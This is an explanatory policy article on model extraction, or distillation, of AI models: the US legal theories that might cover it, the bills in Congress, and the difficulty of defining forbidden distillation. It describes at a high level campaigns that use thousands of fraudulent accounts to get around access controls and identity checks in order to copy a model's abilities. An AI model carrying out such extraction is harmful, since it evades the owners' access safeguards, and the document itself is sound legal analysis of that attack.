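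A company that defends learning from other people's work without their consent has a weak moral case for calling it theft when others learn from its model, even though it has two replies. The first is that a wrong done to authors wouldn't entitle a third party to wrong the AI company. The second draws on *Bartz*, where the court stressed that training on books produced a system able to do things that no single book could. A student model, by contrast, does the same job as its teacher and may compete for the same customers.

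### Four legal theories and their obstacles

In court, whether an existing law covers model stealing matters more than whether it is called theft. Tiwari examines four ways US law might cover it and finds that none is sufficient alone.

**Copyright** probably doesn't protect the victim's answers that the student trains on. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that copyright requires a human author, which a chatbot's answer lacks. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but doesn't make it a Supreme Court precedent. Any copyright in the victim's weights would probably not help the owner either, because a student trained on answers has different weights.

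**Trade secret law** protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights may qualify, but the attacker never obtains them, and the model's answers go to every customer who asks. The owner's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes. The defendants had hired a hacker to collect 43 million quotes from Compulife's public website and used them to build a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the appeals court accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret. It reasoned that using a bot to collect more quotes than any person could might be an improper way to get it. In 2024 the court confirmed that the scraping was improper and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law.

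An owner could argue that millions of automated queries to a language model are improper for the same reason, but Tiwari sees two obstacles. Compulife had given visitors only implicit permission to look up quotes by hand, whereas an AI company expressly permits paying customers to send queries by program. The court also noted that the defendants couldn't have scraped the quotes without copying part of Compulife's copyrighted code.

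Another weakness of the comparison is that each quote was a piece of the secret database, so collecting enough quotes reproduced it, while a language model's answers aren't pieces of its weights. The attacker instead works out how to build something that behaves similarly, which resembles reverse engineering. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means, although an owner could reply that the customer had agreed not to do it.

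**Breach of contract** is the most direct claim, since the terms of service forbid training a competing system on the outputs. It works only against the party that accepted the terms. A company that buys collected answers from a data broker, or sends its queries through an intermediary, may have no contract with the owner. The owner would also have to prove a loss, which again raises the question of how much the student gained from the answers.

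**The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A customer with a valid subscription is authorised, and Tiwari argues that using a system for an unwelcome purpose isn't the same as breaking in. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer hadn't violated the Act by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though his reason was forbidden.

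A claim under the Act is stronger when the attacker had no right to an account at all. The Center for Data Innovation, which also published Maldonado's article, considers violations likely in campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access controls. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running such campaigns. The strongest legal argument in those disputes is therefore about how the companies allegedly gained access, and it would be the same if they had never trained a model.

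### The bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026. The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models, and the department would publish a list of them. A government committee would then decide whether to restrict exports to those found to have attacked after that assessment, and the president could freeze any listed attacker's property in the United States.

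The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill tracker in The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the committee amended the text first, so details of the original wording may no longer apply. A similar bill, the BLADE Act, went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August, according to GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). In November, Tiwari described both bills as still in committee.

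One remaining route was the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers had circulated possible additions to it, including parts of the BLADE Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills about chips, but didn't mention either of the distillation bills. The final text had not yet appeared. If a bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

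Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. MeriTalk reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill wouldn't punish anyone. NIST would have to begin within 180 days of the bill becoming law and publish the standards within a year of completing them, but the bill sets no deadline for completing them. It went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Johnson lists the bill's countries of concern as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, while MeriTalk and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* also include Cuba.

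### Where a definition could draw the line

Any such law has to separate forbidden distillation from the kind that engineers do every day. In the original text of H.R. 8283, a model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- the querying gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
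- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs for such training.

Training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission doesn't count. The definition covers any AI model that an American owner offers through a controlled interface while keeping its weights secret, so it would apply to a bird classifier as well as a chatbot.

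Maldonado objects to the condition about terms of service because these are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and may forbid things that pose little danger. A company could in effect widen a federal sanctions law by editing its website. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. Tiwari is more concerned about American companies that copy each other's models with valid accounts. She wants a law against systematic, large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, for testing whether systems work together, and for comparing products.

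The three approaches lead to different results:

| Conduct | H.R. 8283 as introduced | Maldonado | Tiwari |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a rival model through thousands of false accounts | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| An American company trains a rival model on millions of answers from one paid account, against the terms | fits the definition, but the sanctions apply only to foreign entities | allowed | forbidden |
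| A French university trains a small model on 1,000 answers for a study, against the terms | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| A company trains a student with the owner's permission | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The third row reflects the original H.R. 8283, which also counts any foreign person who attempts a model extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whatever country they come from. Tiwari leaves this out when describing both bills as limited to foreign adversaries. A researcher outside the United States who repeated the experiment by Papernot and colleagues on a commercial classifier could fall under the bill if the classifier's terms forbade training on its outputs.

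A definition based on purpose also requires a way to prove that purpose. H.R. 8283 would allow officials to infer it from the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and timing that matches the development of another model. Honest customers can produce some of the same signs. A software company may send millions of programming requests, and a team that compares models will send long, systematic series of questions on one subject. A low volume is also weak evidence of innocence, since *s1* used only a thousand reasoning traces.

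These uncertainties matter more when the result is a public accusation. Maldonado expects the proposed list of attackers to rely mainly on what AI companies report about their own traffic and asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each name. A related concern is that, under the AI Cyber Defense Act, the companies that complain about distillation would help NIST decide what counts as an attack.
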